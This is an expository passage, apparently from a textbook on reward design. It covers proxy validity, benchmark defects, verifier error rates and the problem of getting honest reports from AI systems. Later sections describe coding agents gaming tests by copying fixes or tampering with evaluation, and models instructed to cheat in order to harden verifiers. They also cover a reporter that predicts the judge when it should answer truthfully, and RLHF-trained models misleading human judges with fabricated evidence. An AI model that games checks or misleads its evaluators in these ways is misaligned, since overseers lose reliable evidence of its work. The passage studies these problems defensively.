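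These results are sensible, but the team had rejected the earlier versions partly because their results were not, so sensible results are weak evidence that the final version measures value. Papers on recommender systems usually report whether engagement went up. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose not to, because a rise in engagement cannot show that a measure meant to differ from engagement is better. That seems right, but the paper provides no outside evidence in its place. It suggests comparing the scores with surveys of what users value but does not report such a comparison.

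Twitter's main feed continued to rely on predicted behaviour. By 2023 the company had published a ranking formula with a separate weight for each kind of behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, predicted negative feedback had a high weight. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a newer system that has no hand-written rules but still scores posts by predicted actions, aiming for more likes and fewer blocks.

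### Engagement and stated preference

A later survey provides some of the missing evidence about engagement, but not about the anchor method. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

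Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a feed of the most recent tweets. Yet users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful proxy on average, but the average hid that it was misleading for politics, where the algorithm favoured much angrier tweets.

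What people say they want is also a proxy. When the researchers re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own ratings, the top tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm selected. But this was almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the designers want value to the user or value to society, and they can't settle that by surveying users. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, so a platform with millions of posts might find some that are better for both the user and society.

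"Value to the user" may not be a single quality. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. They selected participants who showed this gap, so the study does not show how common it is. They also asked each participant to build a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants weighed accuracy and diversity against relevance and entertainment, and struck a different balance depending on who the feed was for.

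A feed can serve aims other than engagement without reducing engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives for six months. It reports that the alternatives reduced political polarisation without a loss of engagement. Polarisation and value to the user are different constructs, though, so a feed could improve on one without improving on the other.

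### Questions to ask of a proposed reward

A score should give similar results for similar inputs before we ask what it means. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a test-based formula one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Consistency is not enough, because predicted cost could be perfectly consistent and still be a bad measure of need. Tests of what a score means are called tests of *validity*, and five kinds are especially useful for judging a reward.

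*Content validity* is whether the reward includes everything the designers mean by the quality, and nothing else. If a platform records only clicks, no formula can turn them into a good measure of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt conclude that platforms have to give users better ways to say what they think.

To check *convergent validity*, the designer tests whether the reward agrees with other measures of the same quality. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measures are sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Tools that use arrests to measure crime will probably agree with each other, because they all miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Two reward models trained on the same raters' judgements could likewise agree because they share the raters' errors.

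*Discriminant validity* fails when a score partly measures something other than the intended quality. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such failures by comparing how 53 models ranked on dozens of standard tests, or benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. Using BBQ accuracy as a reward might therefore improve a model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

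How a test is scored can also matter. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. They may still be good tests, because a quality can have parts that vary independently. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs that need not go together. Weak agreement is a reason to revisit the definition and check whether the quality has several parts that each need their own score.

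A measure has *predictive validity* if its score predicts other things that the quality should affect. Obermeyer and colleagues could test the cost measure because they had separate information about patients' health. For a reward meant to capture value, the separate information might be survey answers that weren't used to build it, or one of the late outcomes discussed in the previous section.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the score. When school districts used test-based scores to decide which teachers to keep, they encouraged teaching to the test, as Campbell had warned. A reward is used mainly for training, which can weaken the link between the reward and the quality it is meant to measure (Goodhart's law), so a designer has to repeat the other four checks on the trained system.

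### How often benchmarks pass these tests

Researchers who build benchmarks for language models face the same questions and often leave them unanswered. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that developers now rely on most.

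Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which apply directly to rewards. One is to measure separately any other skill the task requires. If a test demands answers in a strict format, for example, a model may fail because of the format rather than a lack of the ability being tested. Another is to study the errors. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that also require reading comprehension. They judge it a generally valid test of school maths, but want people to be clearer when they use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. Scores dropped significantly on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because models had seen the originals in training.

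### Asking a panel of experts

If the construct is contested, designers may ask experts to define it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, needed a "true objective" for each of 15 training environments to detect reward hacking. Five experts (three researchers and two people from industry) proposed definitions independently, then went through three rounds of a modified Delphi process, a method in which experts typically see one another's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. A definition passed if at least four of the five experts (80%) rated it 4 or higher out of 5 and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, exceeded 0.7. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely.

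This procedure produces explicit definitions that other people can criticise and that do not depend on one person's preferences. A clear definition also helps people judge cases consistently. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes as reward hacking or not, with a kappa of 0.85. Even specialists can agree less than this. When Bean and colleagues had a second expert review 46 of their papers, the average agreement on a similar scale was 0.52, equivalent to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time.

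Agreement among experts does not establish that their definition is right. Experts with similar training can overlook the same things, and discussion may bring their ratings together without adding any information about the objective. For business applications, Shihab and colleagues used measures such as the *conversion rate*, the share of visitors who buy, as the true objective instead of the click rate. A shop might well prefer the conversion rate, but it also counts customers who were talked into unnecessary purchases. The experts played users, developers and business stakeholders to look for such conflicts in the simulated applications, but real users might have raised objections that the experts did not think of.

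Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over how to measure fairness are really about what fairness is, and therefore about values, and that mathematics can hide this from the people affected. The same applies to a panel's "true objective", so the people it affects should help define it. The designers should record the first-round ratings as well as the final ones. If users and businesses still disagree after three rounds, the panel may have been discussing two different constructs, and averaging the ratings into one score would hide the need to choose between them.

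## Checking the objective by program

Once designers have agreed on what they mean by a quality, checking for it with a program takes fewer resources than any other method. Suppose a company wants a coding agent whose code "will stay maintainable", meaning that other developers can understand it and change it later without undue effort. A program may be unable to check this for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy: nobody has fully stated the requirement, no general procedure can decide it, or the evidence is not in the code.

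### Intent that nobody wrote down

Developers may take "maintainable" to mean different things, such as short functions or few outside dependencies, and a team often discovers what it wanted only when it sees code that lacks it. The Qwen team makes this point in *The Verification Horizon* and adds that such counterexamples are hard to predict.

The team built its own collection of training tasks from changes to public repositories, and some of the task descriptions left out what the project needed. The whole instruction for one task was "do-while loop", but the tests also covered two operators that the instruction did not mention. An agent that correctly added only do-while loops would have failed. Another instruction referred the reader to comments in a private chat channel. The people who made the original changes presumably knew the missing details.

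Writing down more of the requirements helps, especially if the people who will maintain the code write some of them. The list will still be incomplete, so the designers should expect to revise it.

### Properties that no program can decide

Suppose the team does write down a precise requirement, for example that a sorting function must return a correctly sorted list for every input. No general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it meets this requirement. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that the same is true of any property that depends only on what programs do and that some programs have and others don't.

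The proof relies on an earlier result, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. If a checker could always determine whether a function sorts correctly, we could use it to decide whether any program P stops. We would give it a function that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input in the usual way. This function sorts correctly if P stops and never returns anything if P doesn't. Such a checker would therefore contradict the earlier result, so it can't exist.

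Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every possible program. A developer can still prove that one particular function sorts correctly, or build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer can also require the agent to supply a formal proof with its code, since a program can check a finished proof. The Qwen team cites the theorem as independent support for its view that no verifier can be perfect. The theorem supports that view for arbitrary programs, but most of the failures the team reports have more ordinary causes, such as tests that check the wrong thing.

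Finite tests are still useful. One failing test refutes a claim about every input, and passing tests provide evidence if their inputs resemble those that users will supply. If a function fails on 1% of users' inputs, the chance that it passes 300 tests drawn at random from those inputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 passes are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This calculation doesn't hold if the agent has seen the test inputs or training has selected it for passing them.

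Rice's theorem does not apply to maintainability, because maintainability is not a property of a program's behavior. Two programs can behave identically even if one is clear and the other is hard to follow. The theorem does apply to some related requirements, such as that a function behave exactly as it did before refactoring.

### Evidence that is not in the output

Whether code stays maintainable depends partly on what changes people will later need. A payment system written for a single currency may cause no trouble for a shop that sells in one country, but a lot for a shop that later expands abroad. The code could be identical in both shops, so inspecting it could not distinguish the two cases. A check can at most predict how the code would handle likely changes, so it is a surrogate for maintainability.

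Evidence about the past can be missing too. The Qwen team's test scripts examined only the final state of a repository, so they could not distinguish a repair the agent worked out from a published one it copied. A screenshot of a web page similarly doesn't show what happens when someone opens a menu. Designers can get this evidence by recording the agent's actions or operating the page. To get evidence about future changes, they have to wait for the changes or simulate them, as in the tests of code quality over many revisions (see the section on evaluating what training could not measure).

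### What verifier errors do to a score

Even a fairly accurate verifier can produce a misleading score. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are correct. The verifier has a false-fail rate of 5%, so it rejects 10 of the correct attempts, and a false-pass rate of 10%, so it accepts 80 of the wrong ones. It passes 270 attempts in total, which gives a score of 27% when the true success rate is 20%. If training then raises the false-pass rate to 40% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 51% while the true success rate stays at 20%.

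| | Right attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Pass rate | Passes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 27% | 30% |
| After training | 190 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 51% | 63% |

Before training, the verifier classifies 91% of attempts correctly, yet 30% of the attempts it accepts are wrong, because there are four times as many wrong attempts as right ones. The problem is worse on harder tasks. If only 20 of the 1,000 attempts were right, the same verifier would accept 19 right attempts and 98 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted attempts would be wrong.

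After training, the pass rate has nearly doubled with no real gain. Knowing the original error rates does not help. The usual correction is

share truly right = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate).

With the old rates, this gives (0.51 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 48%, when the true share is still 20%. The developer would report a large improvement when there was none, despite having corrected for verifier error.

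The error rates also depend on what the developer counts as right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false pass if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. A test suite might therefore have a low false-pass rate when the objective is a program that works today, and a high one when the objective is a program that will stay maintainable.

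Random errors do surprisingly little damage to training. In the example, before training, right attempts earn an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10, a difference of 0.85. With a false-pass rate of 40%, the difference would still be 0.55. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a common training method and finds that accuracy improves when this difference is positive, stalls when it is zero and declines when it is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested simulated errors in training on coding tasks. With false fails at 5%, raising false passes from 5% to 40% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.887. But when both rates were 50%, so that the verdicts carried no information, the best score was still 0.781. Informative verdicts therefore added only about 0.11 in this experiment.

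An agent can learn to produce whatever a real verifier wrongly accepts, which it could not do if the verifier's errors were random. When it does, the false-pass rate rises during training, as in the table. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured what agents learn from the gaps in real test suites, and the section on training on an imperfect signal covers its results.

### Comparing kinds of verifier

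The Qwen team judges verifiers by three criteria. *Scalability* is whether a verifier can score attempts with few enough resources for training. *Faithfulness* is how fully the score reflects what the user wants. *Robustness* is whether scores stay faithful on unusual outputs and after training has pushed the policy towards high scores. The table applies these criteria to five kinds of verifier, largely following the team's assessments.

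| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | High | Covers only the behaviour tested | Fairly high, though strong agents find gaps |
| Model judge without a rubric | High | Broad but inconsistent | Low |
| Model judge with a rubric | High | Broad and more consistent | Low if it sees only code and screenshots |
| Interactive agent | Moderate, since it must run the software | Includes how the software behaves in use | Higher, since extra code alone earns nothing |
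| User feedback | Depends on having many users | Highest, since it comes from the person with the need | Fairly high |

*Unit tests* run pieces of a program and compare the results with expected ones. They cost little to run, but good ones are expensive to write. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments for AI companies, for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Interviewees put the price of a training task with its grader at roughly $200 to $2,000, and one said that making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Another observed that many solutions may pass the same tests although some are better designed, a difference that matters for maintainability.

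A *rubric* divides a quality into items that a judge scores separately. The Qwen team used rubrics averaging about 26 items for 671 web-page tasks, with items on aspects such as function, content and layout. A language model scored each item from the page's code and screenshots. The total scores put eight AI models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but matched people's judgments in only 34 to 41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement. A rubric can therefore be good enough to compare models and still be a poor reward, because training depends on comparisons between individual attempts. When the team trained a model on scores from judges that saw only code and screenshots, it learned to write longer and longer code.

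Model judges and simpler checking programs tend to make opposite mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how model judges give credit for wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers for mathematics reject many right answers, for example because their form differs from the reference answer. Its remedy is to have a small language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. This reduces false fails, but it can't remove false passes, because the model rechecks only rejected answers.

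Model judges can also be too coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that 27% of comparisons ended in a tie when a standard judge scored attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the usual method records 8, but theirs records 8.4. With a finer scale, the judge scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%. Repeating each judgement 16 times raised this accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Scoring on three criteria gave 75 to 76% when each was used separately and 78.3% when they were combined. Even the best of these judges was wrong about more than a fifth of the pairs. Repetition averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct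 a consistent preference, such as one for long code.

An interactive verifier tests software by using it. In the Qwen team's version for web pages, a model lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form, a browser performs them, and a judge scores recordings of what happened. Training on this score did not make the code longer, and it gave better test results than training on the static judges' scores. The team also had the verifier pick the best of four attempts for a model to learn from, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

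For whole software projects, the team used an agent that writes and runs its own tests against the specification. Early versions often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired faults before scoring or excused failing tests. The team measured how often the agent identified the best of up to four projects, meaning the one that scored highest on the original project's test suite. Better instructions raised this rate from 58% to 67%, but still more detailed instructions lowered it to 60%. An agent that noticed a real flaw the test suite missed would have been marked wrong, so these figures don't show how well it judges anything the suite doesn't test.

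User feedback comes from the person the system is meant to help, but much of it is hard to interpret. The Qwen team had a model label about 536,000 exchanges between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually go straight on to their next request, so a lack of praise is not evidence of failure. The absence of complaints is also not strong evidence that the code is maintainable, because half of the conversations ended within three exchanges, long before anyone would have had to revise the code.

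### Tests that do not match the task

A test suite can run perfectly and still check the wrong thing. To find such cases, the Qwen team built a judge agent that reads the instruction, explores the repository and inspects the tests. The agent judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction requests. In one task, the instruction described a fault that appeared when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so repairing the fault did not change the result. In another, the tests required an output message to contain a spelling mistake from the original code, so they rejected working solutions that spelled the word correctly.

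The judge assessed clarity well but was less accurate about whether the tests matched. In its best configuration, it found 87% of the tasks that human annotators labeled well matched, and the annotators agreed with about 76% of its own "well matched" labels. The team used it to filter training tasks, and a model trained on the filtered set did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third. The filter also showed that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be defective, so a developer who keeps the "hardest" problems for training may be selecting defective ones.

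Public benchmarks have the same defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks taken from real projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

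Some tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, and so rejected correct work. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers named this low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. This difference is plausible because an undeserved pass looks like success, so it gives an investigator less reason to look into it than an unfair failure does. The remaining problems were instructions that omitted requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

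The best pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Models may have passed some of those with incomplete work, or by guessing or remembering what the original developers did. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Its reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so the audit could have missed faults in the other 445.

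### Passing tests and passing review

A maintainer's review checks maintainability more directly than a test suite does. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. The study used SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes. METR did not tell them whether a change came from an agent or a person.

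The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so that 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing changes would still not have been merged. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the adjusted test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed some functional faults as well as differences in quality.

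Agents might be able to write acceptable code despite the gap, because each had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked on old issues without the automated checks they normally use, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR considers its evidence for a widening gap weak, because the trend depends on which models the analysis includes.

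METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked failing changes for 27 issues and found an acceptable change for only one of them. With so small a sample, the true share of such issues could be as high as about 19%, and METR did not choose the cases at random. OpenAI has also reported fundamental design faults in SWE-bench Verified. If the tests wrongly rejected more changes than METR assumed, the true gap would be smaller.

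An earlier and smaller check, METR's *Research Update*, shows what tests typically leave out. An agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing changes like these would take about 26 minutes, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent had therefore done much of the work, though less than a pass suggested.

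A maintainer's approval is also only a prediction of how easy the code will be to change. Maintainers may reject some changes for style that would cause little trouble later, as the results of Pan and colleagues would suggest, and approve others that do cause trouble.

### When agents exploit the check

The false passes in the METR study came mostly from incomplete tests. An agent can also pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding an existing solution or interfering with the evaluation. The Qwen team removed some of these shortcuts from its training environments, but agents still found others. The team then added a monitor that reviewed each attempt's full record of commands, files and network use, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked through recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and added them to the patterns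 the monitor checked for.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. The figures below are averages, and the last row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed without flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall but produced many more clean solutions, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the wrong model.

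The monitor that supplied the training penalty also measured the result, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean solution. A flagged solution may still work, since the agent may have copied a correct repair, but it is poor evidence that the agent can repair software. The Qwen team ran these evaluations on its own model, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

Developers can also make the verifier harder to exploit. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first asked three strong models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, and confirmed successful cheating on 22% of the tasks. They then moved the verifier to a separate environment that the agent could not alter, and transferred only the files that needed grading. Next, in repeated rounds, one model searched for remaining weaknesses while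 another repaired them. They accepted a repair only if known legitimate solutions still passed and a fresh attempt could still solve the task honestly.

They tested the result on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with stronger models than those that had made the repairs. Claude Opus 5, instructed to cheat, succeeded in 69.9% of attempts at first, 30.1% after the separation and 12.1% after the repairs. Its success rate when working honestly hardly changed, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Isolating the verifier helped much less when the model could read the verifier's code. In that case, separation lowered the success rate of cheating only from 99.3% to 96.1%, and the repairs lowered it to 63.1%.

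### Building a verifier

The following procedure applies these findings to the company that wants maintainable code.

1. Write down the intent, with examples. The team might specify that a developer new to the project should be able to add a payment method without editing unrelated files. Before training starts, maintainers should try to think of code that satisfies the wording but that they would still reject, and the team should revise the wording accordingly.

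2. List what the check omits. A test suite might say nothing about documentation, duplicated logic or how the code would cope with a second currency. The team can add a rubric item for duplication, simulate some future requests, and record which omissions it has decided to accept. Omissions that training can affect are the most urgent.

3. Measure both error rates on labelled cases. Maintainers should label attempts that failed as well as attempts that passed, since labelling only the passes would reveal no false fails. The cases should include good solutions that look unlike the reference. If the true false-pass rate is 10%, a random sample of 200 wrong attempts will usually give an estimate between 6 and 14%. Two maintainers should label some of the same cases, because the labels contain errors too.

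4. Isolate the check from the agent. The verifier should run where the agent can't edit it, receive only the files it needs, and keep its code out of the agent's sight. A separate record of the agent's actions can show how it reached its solution. After any repair to the verifier, the team should confirm that known good solutions still pass.

5. Recheck as the policy improves. The error rates from step 3 describe the attempts that the team sampled, so it needs new samples from the current policy, especially of passes. In the earlier example, training raised the share of wrong passes from 30% to 63%. Maintainers who labelled 100 passes before training and another 100 afterwards would almost certainly notice, provided that they can tell a right attempt from a wrong one.

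## When the human judge cannot tell

People can label an attempt as wrong only if they can see what is wrong with it, and sometimes the system has information that they lack. A coding agent may have run a test that failed and left it out of its report. Approval is then a proxy for good work, because the judge rewards what looks good on the evidence available. More time or care may not help if the evidence never reaches the judge. (Judges may also have to give feedback before the consequences of an action exist, a problem for the section on training on an imperfect signal.)

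### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but they can judge the predicted videos. The system learns from their judgments and carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best.

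Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video looks just as good. The predictor's internal calculations probably differ between these cases, since it would be hard to predict a normal picture after a complicated theft without accounting for the fake. *Latent knowledge* is information like this that a model uses but people cannot see in its output.

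To get at this information, developers could train a second output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's calculations. People know the right answers only in simple cases, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's information about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

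### What the training scores can distinguish

Suppose the reporter answers 1,000 training questions and earns a point whenever it agrees with the judge. In 50 of them, glare hides an empty pedestal and the judge always says the diamond is there. The judge is right in the other 950. An honest reporter that knows the truth disagrees with the judge 50 times and earns 950 points. A reporter that predicts the judge can learn the pattern and earn all 1,000, so training favours it.

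| Judge's errors in training | Honest reporter | Judge-predicting reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wrong in glare (5% of cases) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Wrong in a random 5% of cases | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random errors lower both scores equally because neither reporter can predict them. Removing every error raises both scores to 1.00, so training no longer favours the judge-predictor, but it does not favour the honest reporter either.

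A reporter can score higher by copying the judge's errors even if those errors are only partly predictable. Suppose glare affects 10% of cases and the judge is wrong in 60% of those. An honest reporter scores 0.94, while one that always gives the wrong answer in glare scores 0.96. If the judge is wrong in only 40% of the glare cases, the two scores are reversed. For a yes-or-no question, copying raises the score only in kinds of case that the reporter can recognise and where the judge is wrong more often than right.

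### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these results. They represent the environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables, including the agent's answer and its reward, with arrows showing which variables affect which others. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely, and *truthful* if it gives the correct value. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistake in good faith is honest but not truthful. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

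Their first theorem covers an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. When the evaluator makes such mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible expected reward in training is dishonest. The first row of the table is an example.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision for one reward, its best policy depends on the circumstances, and its answer affects nothing except the reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.

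The guarantee covers only situations that occur in training, and the paper counts an agent as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer. An agent that copied the judge's mistake about glare but answered every other question honestly would also score 1.00. Real training seldom reaches the highest possible score, so it might still produce an honest reporter that scores 0.95, although the rewards discourage this.

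The second theorem is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between all agents with the highest possible reward, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under this assumption, training may produce the judge-predictor. The theorem does not give the probability, which could be 90% or one in a million.

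The argument depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might produce any agent with a perfect score. Under that assumption, training might produce the judge-predictor, because its score is perfect. The proof establishes that perfect score by showing that truth and the evaluator's opinion reward the same policies when the evaluator is always right.

The paper's title therefore goes well beyond what Friedl and colleagues prove. They show that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent if they judge it only by its behaviour and have no other reason to expect one high-scoring agent rather than another. A method that produced an honest agent 99% of the time would be consistent with that result.

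Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, so they are probably more likely to produce one kind of reporter than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they could not say which reporter training would produce, and a language model trained on human writing might learn to predict what people believe just as easily.

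Developers could use information about the model or its training to distinguish an honest reporter from one that models the judge. If a reporter's internal calculations showed that it was modelling the judge, they could reject it despite its perfect score. They could also train many reporters in the same way and test them on cases where the judge is wrong but the developers know the truth. Consistently honest answers would be good evidence that such reporters are honest in similar cases, but would not prove that they are honest in much harder ones. Friedl and colleagues leave the use of internal information to future work.

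*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to train a model when human judges cannot reliably assess its answers. The model learns to respond to evaluators of varying reliability, and at deployment the developers ask it to respond as if to an ideal one. Since no ideal evaluator is available during training, the method works only if the model extrapolates correctly from the imperfect ones.

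Developers can also collect labels from someone who knows more than the judge. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault while another watches, and the person who tampered supplies the right answer. If the watcher would miss the tampering in 10% of the training cases, a reporter that predicts the watcher's answer scores 0.90 and an honest one scores up to 1.00. But a reporter could also reach 1.00 by predicting what a person would conclude after checking for every trick known to people. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands, so the method should help with ordinary deception but does not settle the hardest cases.

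### Does training on approval mislead people?

An early experiment with human judges suggested that it can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied training on a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on judgments of such arguments or from one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots. The other model wrote programs and received a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

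The human judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Training raised approval but hardly improved correctness in any of the three settings.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
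| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved cannot explain the increase. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and did not relax their efforts.

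Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original paper's training setup. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not check the answers against them. The passages given to the policy in training were cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% lacked the information needed to answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

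They repeated the training in one of the three settings, the general reward model, with a newer policy model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was an intended part of a realistic evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

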